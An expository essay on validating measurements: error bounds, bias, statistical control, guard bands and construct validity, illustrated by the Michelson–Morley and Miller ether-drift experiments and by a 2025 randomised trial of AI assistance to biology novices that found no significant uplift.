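# Validating a measurement before trusting its conclusion: error bounds and discriminating power in physics, medicine and AI evaluation

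## Measurement error, error bounds and the size of an effect

Measurement error is the difference between a measured value and the true value. Metrology, the science of measurement, starts from the fact that this error is practically never zero and that its exact size is ordinarily unknown. People in post offices, hospitals, physics laboratories and AI testing can still settle many questions by measuring, because those questions depend only on which side of a threshold the true value falls.

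Suppose postage is higher for letters over 100 g, and a kitchen scale is accurate to within 2 g. If the scale shows 110 g, the true weight is between 108 and 112 g, so the letter needs the higher postage. We can conclude this without knowing the exact error, because we know it is at most 2 g. If the scale had shown 101 g, the true weight could have been anywhere from 99 to 103 g, and we could not have told which postage the letter needed, even though the scale was just as accurate.

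Let x be the reading, T the threshold and B the error bound, a size that the error has been shown, or at least argued, not to exceed. If the margin |x − T| is larger than B, the true value lies on the same side of T as the reading, because it is at most B away from x. A small error is therefore not enough unless the margin exceeds its bound. A bathroom scale accurate to 1 kg can show that a 31 kg suitcase exceeds a 23 kg limit, because the margin is 8 kg. A balance accurate to 1 mg cannot show that a tablet exceeds 500 mg if the reading is 500.4 mg, because the margin is only 0.4 mg.

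Suppose a measurement with error bound B is used to choose between two values, a and b. A reading fits a value if it lies within B of it, so no reading can fit both if a and b are more than 2B apart. A reading may fit neither, in which case either both values are wrong or the bound is. The measurement's discriminating power is the distance between a and b relative to B. Often one of the values is zero, as when a drug may do nothing or a force may not exist, and the distance is then the size of the effect. A null result, meaning a reading x that the experimenter cannot distinguish from zero, still allows any true effect up to x + B, so how much it rules out depends on B.

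We therefore cannot judge a measurement without knowing its purpose. Miller notes in *Types of Measurement Error* that a position accurate to a few centimetres is almost always enough to tell which city one is in. An error of a kilometre would usually be acceptable too, except near the city limits. Pontius (1974), in *Notes on the Fundamentals of Measurement and Measurement as a Production Process*, started the design of a measurement from the error the task can tolerate, and considered the best process to be the one that gives adequate data for the least effort.

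### Random and systematic error

Random error varies from one repetition of a measurement to the next, while systematic error stays the same or at least has the same direction each time. If someone weighs the letter ten times, random error will scatter the readings a little, and averaging them reduces it. If the scale shows 5 g with nothing on it, this systematic error adds 5 g to every reading and therefore to the average.

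Churchill Eisenhart, who headed the statistical laboratory of the US National Bureau of Standards, put this into mathematical form in *Realistic Evaluation of the Precision and Accuracy of Instrument Calibration Systems* (1963). If a measurement is repeated indefinitely, the running average settles at a number μ, the limiting mean. If the true value is τ, the systematic error (or bias) is μ − τ. Single readings scatter around μ with standard deviation σ, and averages of n independent readings scatter with standard deviation σ/√n. Averaging four readings therefore halves the random error, and averaging 144 cuts it to a twelfth, but the bias stays the same.

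One of his illustrations compares an unbiased instrument with σ = 2.5 units and a biased one that reads 2 units high with σ = 0.72. Averages of 144 readings from the first hardly ever miss the truth by as much as 1 unit. Averages of 12 readings from the second cluster just as tightly, but practically all of them miss by more than 1 unit. Someone who saw only how closely the averages agreed could not tell the two instruments apart. The biased instrument is still the better choice for someone who will measure only once and can tolerate an error of 4 units. About 10% of single readings from the unbiased instrument are wrong by 4 units or more, against practically none from the biased one.

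Independence matters in practice because readings taken on the same day can share an error. The statistician William Gosset, who wrote as "Student", reported in 1917 that he had yet to meet a chemical or physical determination that did not depend on the day he made it. Eisenhart gave the consequence that if the daily averages scatter with standard deviation σ_b and readings within a day with σ_w, then n readings on each of k days have an average whose variance (the square of its standard deviation) is σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(kn). If both standard deviations are 1 g, the average of twenty weighings in one afternoon has a standard deviation of 1.02 g, nearly all of it due to variation between days. Spreading the same twenty weighings over ten days, two a day, reduces it to 0.39 g.

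A correction for a known systematic error may remove only part of it. When Albert Michelson measured the speed of light in 1879, he corrected his readings for temperature. According to Eisenhart, the corrected results still varied with temperature. Michelson had allowed for the thermal expansion of his apparatus but not for the humidity of the summer air at Annapolis, which rose and fell with the temperature and changed how the air bent light.

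Statistics can put limits on μ but cannot establish how close μ is to the true value. Eisenhart left that judgment to knowledge of the subject, skill and intuition. For this reason, tests of an instrument are part of the evidence for any result later obtained with it.

### Where a bound comes from

An experimenter can bound an error without knowing its distribution, which is how often errors of each size occur. The simplest way is to measure a known reference, such as a certified 100 g weight, which shows a scale's error at 100 g. A blank, a sample that contains none of the substance sought, shows how large a reading the apparatus gives when there is nothing to detect. The experimenter can also plant a signal by adding a known amount of the substance and checking that the apparatus recovers it. If reversing the apparatus changes the sign of the true effect but not of the instrument's own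 offset, comparing the two readings separates them, as when a builder turns a spirit level end for end. If an independent method with different weaknesses gives a different result, at least one of the two is in error. Sometimes a physical limit bounds the error. Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree, so if a workshop stays within 5 degrees of the temperature at which a 300 mm steel rule is correct, expansion cannot put the rule out by more than about 0.02 mm.

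Pontius described a way to bound an object's mass with three weighings. The operator weighs a standard, then the object, then the standard together with a small extra weight of known mass. If the balance's indication for the object falls between the other two indications, the object's mass lies between the other two masses. This conclusion requires only that the balance gives a higher indication for a heavier load and stays steady for the three weighings.

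Each of these tests gives an error bound for the conditions of the test, and applying that bound to other conditions requires further argument. Phillips, Estler and colleagues (2001), in *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept*, give the example of a micrometer, a screw gauge that grips an object between two small metal faces. A technician checks it against flat blocks of known length and finds it accurate. That check does not show that it will measure the diameters of balls accurately, because a ball touches each face at a single point, so any unevenness in the faces matters. The flat blocks could not reveal this unevenness because they are larger than the faces.

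### Two bounds for counted results

Much of medicine and nearly all AI evaluation work with counts, such as the number of patients who recovered or the number of tasks a model passed. Mathematics alone can bound the random error in these counts.

If an AI system passes 288 of 400 independent tasks, its observed pass rate is 72%, but another 400 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different rate. An inequality proved by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1963 limits how likely a large error is. If n independent results all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from its expected value by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound to 5% with n = 400 gives t = 0.068. In at least 95% of such tests, the observed rate therefore lies within 6.8 percentage points of the underlying rate, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 65.2% to 78.8%.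 At this confidence level, we can conclude that the underlying rate exceeds 60%, but not that it exceeds 70%, because the interval includes values below 70%.

The tasks need not be equally hard, and the scores may follow any distribution between 0 and 1. The usual normal approximation would give a narrower interval, about 4.4 points either way, because it assumes more about the scores. The bound still assumes that the scores are independent, which can be badly wrong. If the 400 tasks are 40 tasks in ten variants each, and the variants always pass or fail together, n is 40 and the bound grows to 21 points.

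The other result, the "rule of three", applies when no failures have been observed. After n independent trials without a failure, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is close to 3/n. Four hundred trials without a failure give a limit of 0.75%. This is far tighter than the one-sided margin of about 6 percentage points that Hoeffding's inequality would give for the same trials, because the rule of three uses the fact that the count was zero. The limit is still weak for rare failures, since showing in this way that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without one.

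Both results bound only random error. If the check that counts failures catches half of them, the 0.75% limit applies to the failures it catches, and the limit on all failures is 1.5%. The limit on all failures is unknown if nobody has tested what share of them the check catches.

### Adding errors up, and getting rid of them

Most measurements have several sources of error. Experimenters list them in an uncertainty budget, with a size for each and a combined total. For a distance measured with a metal tape, Eisenhart named wrongly numbered divisions, uneven spacing, sag, stretch and temperature. If, for illustration, their bounds were 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 mm, the worst case would be their sum, 10 mm, which would occur if every error were at its limit and in the same direction. The alternative, root-sum-square, takes the square root of the sum of the squared bounds, which gives √26, or about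 5.1 mm.

With a margin of 7 mm, the verdict depends on whether one uses the worst-case sum or the smaller root-sum-square total. Root-sum-square is correct for the standard deviations of independent errors, which partly offset each other by chance. The result is another standard deviation, a typical size that the actual error will sometimes exceed. If the inputs are hard limits, the result is no longer a hard limit. Errors in a budget can also be dependent, as the tasks above were, because sag and stretch both depend on how hard the surveyor pulls. Eisenhart conceded that combining bounds on systematic errors always involves some arbitrariness, and he would not attach a confidence level to the total unless the systematic part was negligible. The worst-case sum does not require independence, but it is pessimistic, often very much so when the list is long. Neither total covers a source of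 error missing from the list.

An error shared by two readings cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If a scale reads 5 g high and two letters show 104 g and 98 g, the first is still 6 g heavier. If the true weights are τ₁ and τ₂ and the shared error is s, the readings are τ₁ + s and τ₂ + s, and their difference is τ₁ − τ₂. Miller describes how GPS reference stations at precisely surveyed points record the momentary error in position, so that nearby receivers can subtract it from their own positions. Eisenhart describes a similar method for calibrating thermometers. A water bath is very difficult to hold at constant temperature, so the technician lets it warm at a steady rate and reads each thermometer twice, at equal times before and after the midpoint of the session. The average of each pair of readings then corresponds to the same bath temperature, so the drift cancels.

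Subtracting one reading from another cancels only the errors they share. Independent random errors combine, so when two readings are equally uncertain, their difference is √2 times as uncertain as either one. A scale that reads 2% high, rather than 5 g high, turns a difference of 6 g into 6.12 g. If one weighs the letters on different days, the measured difference also includes the full effect of anything that changed in between.

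When an error can only go in one direction, some conclusions also hold whatever its size. Suppose the scale's only fault is dirt on the pan, which can only add weight. A reading of 99 g then proves that the letter is under 100 g, but with a reading of 101 g we can't tell whether the letter is over 100 g unless we know the most the dirt could weigh. *Evaluating Destructive Measurements* (Wheeler, 2017) applies this reasoning to tests that destroy the sample, where nobody can measure the same thing twice. The tester takes pairs of similar samples, measures one after the other and averages the differences over many pairs. These differences include any real difference between the samples as well as the error of the test, so their average is an upper bound on that error. The test is adequate if this bound is small enough for the purpose, but a bound that is too large may be due to differences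 between the samples.

### Statistical control

Every bound obtained by testing also depends on the instrument behaving in use as it did in the test. Eisenhart made this a strict requirement. He wrote that until repeated measurements of the same thing show what industrial engineers call a state of statistical control, the operation "cannot be regarded in any logical sense as measuring anything at all". A process is in statistical control when its readings behave like random draws from one stable distribution. The distribution can have any shape, but it must be stable, because otherwise past readings are no guide to future ones.

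The usual check is a control chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised for factory production. It plots the averages of small groups of readings in the order they were taken, with limits three standard deviations above and below the centre. Eisenhart quotes an American standard of the time that called for at least 25 successive groups within the limits before anyone assumed control. Close agreement between readings is not enough to establish control. If someone repeatedly weighs a small metal object on an ordinary balance to the nearest gram, the readings will all be identical because they are too coarse to show any variation.

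Eisenhart admitted that many measurement processes cannot meet this requirement as stated, because they cannot produce strictly independent readings from one fixed distribution. He therefore also accepted processes whose readings varied from day to day, provided that the variation itself was stable. A process that failed even this test could still be used for comparisons within one day, if the differences it gave held steady from day to day. Carroll Croarkin, in a retrospective with the same title as Eisenhart's paper, counts the demand for control among three ideas that the bureau's metrologists adopted at once. Another was that every result must carry a statement of uncertainty that includes any possible source of bias.

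### Guard bands

Inspectors and regulators have to decide even when a reading falls close to the threshold. If an inspector simply compares the reading with the limit, a reading right at the limit leaves up to a 50% chance of a wrong decision. *Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2012), the International Organization of Legal Metrology's edition of the metrology guide JCGM 106, describes a remedy called a guard band, which is a strip between the legal limit and the limit that the inspector applies to readings. A post office that wanted to be sure of never carrying an overweight letter at the cheap rate would, with the 2 g scale, accept only readings of 98 g or less. One that wanted to be sure of never overcharging would charge extra only above 102 g. Each choice lowers the risk of one mistake and raises the risk of the other, so where to put the band depends on a judgment, not a measurement,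 of which mistake is worse.

In the guide's example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% of the measured speed. The limit is 100 km/h, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a fine. Assuming normally distributed errors, they should fine only drivers measured at 107 km/h or more. A driver measured at 104 km/h would not be fined, although the probability that they were speeding is about 97% under the same assumption.

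Another example in the OIML guide shows how a planted signal can set the width of the guard band. A laboratory tests animals for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter. Some animals also produce it naturally, so the law sets a threshold of 2.00 µg/L. The laboratory adds a known amount of nandrolone, close to the threshold, to ten blank samples and measures them. It finds no significant systematic error and a standard deviation of 0.20 µg/L. Because the scatter is estimated from only ten samples, 95% confidence requires a guard band of 1.83 standard deviations, or 0.37 µg/L. The laboratory therefore treats a sample as suspect at 2.37 µg/L or above.

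### Construct validity

Everything so far has assumed that the instrument measures the quantity we want to know. That assumption can fail even for the diameter of a drilled hole. No real hole is a perfect circle, so different methods give different diameters. A micrometer gives the distance between two points on the wall, a coordinate measuring machine gives the diameter of the circle that best fits many points, and a plug gauge gives the diameter of the widest cylinder that will go in. Phillips and colleagues point out that better instruments will never make these diameters agree, because each method measures a different thing. Which diameter is relevant depends on what the hole is for, and someone fitting a shaft into it needs the one from the plug gauge.

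Measurements of mental abilities are far harder to validate because there is no physical object to check them against. In the 1950s, psychologists introduced the term "construct validity" for whether a test score reflects the trait people take it to measure, such as intelligence or anxiety. The same question arises for an AI system that passes 72% of 400 programming tasks. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance between 72% and the pass rate on all tasks of that kind. It doesn't show whether that pass rate predicts how well the system would do as a programmer, and running 4,000 more tasks of the same kind would only make the estimate of the pass rate more precise. Evidence about job performance has to come from outside the test, for instance by comparing scores with performance in actual jobs.

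## The Michelson–Morley experiment: finding nothing with a tight bound

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light, being a wave, needed a medium to travel in, as sound needs air. They called it the luminiferous ether and supposed that it filled all space. Augustin-Jean Fresnel assumed that the ether stays at rest while the Earth moves through it. This accounted for aberration, a small yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars. It also implied that an "ether wind" of about 30 km/s, the Earth's orbital speed, should blow through every laboratory. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this wind in 1887 and found no sign of it.

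Such a wind should delay light more on a round trip along the wind than on one across it. Suppose a boat does 5 km/h in still water, and a wide river flows at 3 km/h. The boat needs 2 hours to go 4 km upstream and half an hour to come back. To go straight across, it has to steer partly against the current, which leaves 4 km/h for the crossing. Going 4 km across and back therefore takes 2 hours instead of 2½. The difference for light is far smaller, because light moves 10,000 times as fast as the Earth. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell considered it much too small to measure. Michelson tried anyway, and described his first attempt in *The Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1881).

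### The expected shift

Michelson's instrument, the interferometer, splits a beam of light at a half-silvered mirror. The two halves travel at right angles, return from mirrors at the ends of their paths and recombine in a telescope. The light is bright where their crests coincide and dark where crests meet troughs, which produces stripes called fringes. If one path lengthens by one wavelength relative to the other, the pattern shifts sideways by one fringe. A shift of a tenth of a fringe therefore corresponds to a change in path length of about 0.00005 mm.

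Let D be the length of each arm, c the speed of light and v the speed of the wind. Along the wind, light moves at c − v relative to the apparatus on the way out and at c + v on the way back. The trip takes D/(c − v) + D/(c + v), and in that time the light covers about 2D(1 + v²/c²). Across the wind, the mirrors move sideways while the light travels, so the light follows two slanting lines totalling about 2D(1 + v²/2c²). The paths therefore differ by Dv²/c².

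This difference can't be read off directly, because the experimenter does not know where the fringes would lie without a wind. If the whole instrument turns through 90 degrees, however, the arms change places and the difference changes sign. Any fixed inequality between the arms stays the same and drops out of the comparison. With a wavelength λ, the fringes should move by

2Dv²/(λc²).

In 1887 D was about 11 m, or 20 million wavelengths of yellow light. The ratio v/c is 1/10,000, so v²/c² is one part in 100 million, and the expected shift is 2 × 20 million / 100 million = 0.4 fringe.

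### The trial of 1881

Michelson's first interferometer had brass arms 1.2 m long. He expected a shift of 0.08 fringe from the Earth's orbital motion alone, twice the correct figure of 0.04, because he had overlooked the slanting path of the light that crosses the ether wind. Alfred Potier in Paris pointed out the mistake the following winter.

Michelson could read the position of a fringe only to about a twelfth of its width, which is twice the effect he was looking for, so he had to rely on averages. Over four series of five turns each, the average difference between the north–south and east–west positions was 0.022 fringe. He also compared the two diagonal directions, where he expected no effect, and got 0.034. This second comparison served as a blank, and it shows that the errors were nearly as large as the correctly calculated effect.

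Michelson noticed that much of this came from a gradual drift of the fringes, so he fitted a straight line to the drift and subtracted it. The remaining differences were 0.004 and 0.015 fringe, and he concluded that the hypothesis of a stationary ether was wrong. To tell 0.04 fringe from zero, a measurement needs an error bound below half the separation, or 0.02. The corrected figures are below this value and the uncorrected ones are above it, so his conclusion depended on the correction being sound. In *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether*, the report of the 1887 experiment, Michelson and Morley conceded that the expected effect had been "barely beyond the limits of errors of experiment" and that the conclusion "might well be questioned".

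The first instrument was also very sensitive to disturbances. Michelson had to move it from Berlin to a cellar in Potsdam, and even there, someone stamping on the pavement 100 m away made the fringes disappear. He calculated that a temperature difference of a hundredth of a degree between the arms would move the fringes three times as far as the ether wind would. The arms also bent as the instrument turned, which produced a large shift in one particular direction. He traced this shift to the support by turning the support 90 degrees and finding that the direction of the shift changed by 90 degrees too.

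### The repeat of 1887

Michelson and Morley made the effect larger instead of trying to read the fringes more finely. Four mirrors at each corner of the new instrument sent the light back and forth, which lengthened its path about tenfold and raised the expected shift from 0.04 to 0.4 fringe.

Michelson and Morley mounted the optical parts on a block of stone 1.5 m square and 0.3 m thick, which floated on mercury. The stone could turn with almost no friction or bending, and its mass damped vibrations. Bending was a more serious problem than vibration, because an error that varies with the instrument's orientation looks like an ether wind and is not removed by averaging. A wooden cover kept out draughts and slowed temperature changes.

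The stone turned continuously, once every six minutes, and the observer took a reading at each of sixteen marks around the trough. The experimenters kept it moving because the strain of stopping it for each reading had disturbed the fringes for at least half a minute, long enough for temperature changes to begin moving them too. Each session lasted six turns, and averaging over them reduced both random reading error and any disturbance not synchronized with the rotation.

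Each arm of the interferometer lies along the ether wind twice per turn, so the wind should shift the fringes back and forth twice per turn. Michelson and Morley therefore averaged the readings from the first half of the turn with those from the second half. This preserves the wind's effect, which is the same in both halves, and cancels any error that swings one way in the first half and the opposite way in the second.

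Michelson and Morley observed at noon on three days in July 1887 and at about six in the evening on three days. An ether wind that blew vertically through the instrument would affect both arms equally and go unnoticed, but six hours later the Earth's rotation would have tilted the laboratory so that the same wind blew mostly horizontally. They also turned the stone anticlockwise at noon and clockwise in the evening, so an error that depended on the order of the readings would have run through the compass directions in opposite orders in the two sets.

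The fringes drifted despite all this. At noon on 8 July they moved by more than half a fringe during an average turn, more than the whole expected effect. The experimenters could still look for the effect because the drift went mainly in one direction, while an ether wind would have moved the fringes back and forth.

Michelson and Morley plotted the averaged readings next to a curve showing one-eighth of the predicted shift, and even that curve swung clearly more than the readings. They concluded that the actual shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the prediction, or 0.02 fringe, and probably less than a fortieth, or 0.01 fringe. The two rival answers, 0.4 fringe and zero, therefore differed by twenty times the error bound, whereas in the 1881 experiment they had differed by hardly more than the errors.

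The limit on the wind's speed is much looser than the limit on the shift, because the shift is proportional to v². If the shift is below 1/20 of the prediction, the speed is below √(1/20), or 0.22, of the orbital speed, and a shift below 1/40 gives 0.16. Michelson and Morley wrote that the speed was certainly less than a quarter of the orbital speed (7.5 km/s) and probably less than a sixth (5 km/s). Halving the limit on the speed requires reducing the error in the shift fourfold. The experiment could therefore easily exclude a wind of 30 km/s, but it could barely test for a wind of 3 km/s, which would have moved the fringes by only 0.004.

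### Would the instrument have shown a wind?

A null result is evidence only if the instrument would have responded had the effect been there. An interferometer with jammed mirrors would also have shown no ether wind. Michelson and Morley met this requirement in part. They adjusted the fringes with a screw that lengthened one light path, so they knew the fringes responded to changes in the path. They also measured the width of the fringes on the scale of their reading device, where one division corresponded to 0.02 wavelength. The drift of the fringes also showed that they were free to move and that the observer recorded it when they did.

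Michelson and Morley did not report moving the fringes back and forth twice per turn by a known small amount to check that their averages recovered it. This would have tested the whole procedure, including the arithmetic. It was practical to do, because a small weight on a corner or arm of an interferometer bends it slightly and shifts the fringes. K. K. Illingworth used calibrated weights in this way in 1927 to measure shifts as small as 0.002 fringe.

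A weight can show that the fringes respond to a change in path length, but nobody could produce an ether wind of known speed to check that it changes the path length according to the formula, so Michelson and Morley had to rely on theory for that step.

Michelson and Morley also knew that the Sun's own motion through space might by chance have cancelled most of the Earth's orbital motion in July 1887. They thought this very unlikely and announced that they would repeat the experiment every three months. If the cancellation had been complete in July, the two motions would have added up to 60 km/s by January and produced a shift of 1.6 fringes. Dayton Miller (1933) stressed in *The Ether-Drift Experiment and the Determination of the Absolute Motion* that the repeats never took place. Later versions of the experiment filled the gap. Miller, a physicist, and Morley observed in June, July, August,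 October and November of various years between 1902 and 1905 and found nothing near 30 km/s in any of those months.

### Dayton Miller's signal

Miller did not accept that the true answer was zero. If the Earth drags the ether along at its surface, the drag ought to weaken with altitude, so it was natural to expect some wind high above sea level, according to the Einstein Papers' *Introduction to Volume 15*. In 1921 Miller took an interferometer with an effective arm length of 32 m to Mount Wilson in California, 1,750 m above sea level, and found a periodic shift corresponding to an ether wind of about 10 km/s. He returned for a much longer series in 1925 and 1926, with about 200,000 single readings in total (Miller, 1934). He also reanalysed the 1887 data and derived speeds of 8.8 km/s at noon and 8.0 km/s in the evening.

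He tested his instrument more thoroughly than Michelson and Morley had tested theirs. He found that 282 g on the end of an arm moved the fringes by one width. He replaced the steel frame with concrete and brass to rule out magnetism, reversed the rotation, loaded the float unevenly and pointed electric heaters at the frame. None of these changes produced or removed the periodic shift. Heat did produce a periodic shift when he directed it at the air in the light path and covered the glass casing very unevenly.

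In 1955 Robert Shankland and three colleagues reanalysed Miller's records and attributed the periodic shift to temperature, and most physicists accepted their explanation. In 2006 Thomas Roberts objected, in *An Explanation of Dayton Miller's Anomalous "Ether Drift" Result*, that they had shown only a loose correlation with temperature and had not explained how temperature could imitate an ether wind so well. His own explanation starts from the drift of the fringes, which was about 6 fringe widths in one typical run of twenty turns, while the signal Miller extracted had an amplitude of 0.06. Miller had assumed that the drift was linear within each turn and subtracted it.

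Roberts tested that assumption with Miller's own readings. A true wind has the same effect at two positions half a turn apart, so any difference between the readings there must be drift. If the drift were linear, the reading at the halfway point of each turn would lie midway between those at the start and the end. He found that some were off from that midpoint by as much as half a fringe, almost ten times the claimed signal.

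He also showed why the leftover drift looked like a wind. Averaging twenty turns removes every fluctuation that does not repeat with the rotation, and averaging the two halves of the turn removes the one that repeats once per turn. The slowest fluctuation left repeats twice per turn. It dominates because slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones in a slow drift, so the result is a fairly smooth wave with exactly the period Miller expected. Analysing more readings in the same way would not have helped, because the procedure itself produced the wave shape.

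Roberts then fitted the drift separately in 67 runs, discarded 14 because the instrument was too unstable, and found no signal in the other 53, which gave an upper limit of 6 km/s at 90% confidence. His fit moved in steps of 0.1 fringe, coarser than the disputed signal, so the exact zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. His test of the straight-line assumption is the stronger part of his case. *The classical ether-drift experiments* (2013), which defends a minority reading of the old data, disputes that test too, on the grounds that Shankland's team had checked the assumption on all of Miller's data and found it remarkably good. It also concedes that the directions in which Miller found the largest shifts never fitted Miller's own account of the Earth's motion.

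The 1887 procedure was nearly the same as Miller's. In three of its six sessions, Roberts found that the drift departed from a straight line by more than his error estimate, but he still considered the limit of 7.5 km/s valid. Even if Miller had been right about those data, a wind of 8.8 km/s would produce only 9% of the shift expected from Fresnel's ether. The "certain" limit of a twentieth would then have been somewhat too strict, but 0.4 fringe would be just as firmly excluded. The dispute was about whether the remaining few hundredths of a fringe came from wind or drift, which the 1887 instrument could not have settled.

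### Later limits and the theories that survived

Other experimenters soon reached limits well below Miller's 10 km/s. In 1930 Georg Joos, who recorded the fringes photographically with a quartz interferometer, put the wind at no more than 1.5 km/s. Modern versions replace the fringes with optical resonators, pairs of mirrors between which light resonates only at certain frequencies. These frequencies depend on the speed of light along the resonator, so experimenters rotate two resonators set at right angles and check whether their frequencies change relative to each other. In 2009 such experiments found no change at a level of about one part in 10¹⁷, more than ten million times smaller than the 1887 bound of a few parts in 10¹⁰. On the simple theory of 1887, this result would limit the wind to roughly a metre per second.

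Yet some ether theories predict no shift, so a tighter bound cannot rule them out. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently proposed that objects moving through the ether contract slightly along their direction of motion. A contraction by a fraction v²/2c², about 8 millionths of a millimetre for the 1.5 m stone, shortens the path along the wind to 2D(1 + v²/2c²). This equals the path across the wind, so the fringes stay still whatever the wind speed. Morley and Miller repeated the experiment with pine wood holding the mirrors apart, to check whether the contraction depended on the material. They found that if pine contracted at all, it contracted by the same amount as sandstone.

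An ether carried along completely by the Earth would also produce no fringe shift. George Stokes had proposed such an ether in the 1840s, and Michelson quoted him with approval in 1881. By 1887 Lorentz had shown that Stokes's assumptions contradicted each other, but a partly dragged ether remained possible. Morley and Miller reported in 1905 that some people thought the experiment proved only that "the ether in a certain basement room is carried along with it". In the same year Albert Einstein published the special theory of relativity, which predicts a null result without any ether.

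Thorndike (1930), in *An Experimental Test of Einstein's Time Transformation Equation*, noted that existing experiments fitted both relativity and, "equally well", a theory in which lengths contract, as Lorentz proposed, but time runs at the same rate for everyone. Telling the two theories apart required an instrument for which they predicted different readings. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike used an interferometer with one arm much shorter than the other. Under the second theory, its fringes should shift over the months as the Earth's speed through the ether changes. In 1932 they reported finding no such shift.

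## A laboratory trial of AI help in biology: finding nothing with a wide bound

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do well on written tests of biology. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. If such models could also guide untrained people through laboratory work, many more people might be able to produce a dangerous virus. Written tests can't show whether models can give that guidance, because much of the skill is in handling equipment and judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

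In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial that found no significant difference between novices who had AI help and novices who had only the internet. Michelson and Morley's null result excluded the predicted effect by a wide margin, but this one is compatible with AI help doubling the success rate, leaving it unchanged or reducing it somewhat.

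### The trial

The researchers recruited 153 adults in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm. Both arms could use search engines, textbooks and videos. The AI arm could also use the language models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind offered at the time, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

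Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and the virus does not cause disease. Three tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Participants were told what to achieve but not how, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

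Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered its primary endpoint, or main outcome, as the share of each arm that completed all three core tasks. They planned to test only for a benefit from AI (a one-sided test). The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each came from, so their expectations could not favour either arm. After the sessions, but before anyone unblinded the data, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production to what their own staff could achieve with the supplied materials. They counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not completing the sequence.

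### Four people against five

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). The AI arm's rate was 0.79 times the internet arm's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was 1.4 percentage points in the internet arm's favor, with an interval from 9.9 points worse for the AI arm to 6.9 points better. An increase of 6.9 points would roughly double the internet arm's rate.

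With one more success in the AI arm, the two success rates would have been nearly equal, at 6.5% and 6.6%. With two more, the AI arm's rate would have been 1.18 times the internet arm's. With one more success in the AI arm and one fewer in the internet arm, it would have been 1.23 times as high. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges in its plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

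The test gave a P value of 0.76. If AI made no difference, the AI arm would do at least this well, relative to the internet arm, in about 76% of such trials. That figure is not the probability that AI makes no difference. A significant result would have required a large difference between the arms. With five successes in the internet arm, the AI arm would have needed about 13. Even 12, which is 2.4 times the internet arm's rate, would not have been enough.

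The researchers had planned a more sensitive trial. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the sequence, and about 75 people per arm would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 experts in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues quote forecasts from this survey of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The tasks were much harder than expected, so there were few successes to compare.

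### An estimate from all five tasks

Because so few people completed the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the pass and fail results on all five tasks. The model treats the effect of AI as similar but not identical across tasks, so results on the easier tasks inform the estimates for the harder ones. It also allows for differences in skill between participants. AI multiplied the success rate by an estimated 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by an estimated 1.32 for the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35).

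A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data, the model and a prior, which describes the values the analyst considered plausible beforehand. A confidence interval does not give such a probability for a single trial, because its 95% refers to repetitions of the trial. The credible interval is only as reliable as the model, and Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how the trial had gone. However, they also tried three other versions of the model, which gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

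The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 excludes a tripling of the success rate on a typical task, so under the statistical model's assumptions AI very probably did not help that much. The interval includes a doubling, no effect (a ratio of 1), and a ratio of 0.8, which would mean that AI made success a fifth less likely. Harm is plausible because the AI models often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. The statistical model gives a probability of 85.5% that AI helped at all. If we approximate its results with a log-normal curve that has the same interval, the probability of more than a doubling is about 13%, and of more than a tripling about 1%.

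Some of the detailed results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI arm, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the internet arm, and the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner on average. The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because a participant who gives up at an early step also counts as missing every later step of that task, so an early lead can persist through the rest of it.

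### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that AI makes no difference, and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. A very small trial will therefore nearly always find "no significant difference", whether or not AI makes a difference. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

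The safety question is whether the help is too small to matter, which an equivalence test is designed to answer. The experimenter first chooses a margin M, the smallest effect that would matter, and assumes that the true effect is at least that large. The experimenter can conclude that the effect is smaller than M only if the data contradict this assumption. A small trial therefore usually ends with "not shown" instead of "no difference".

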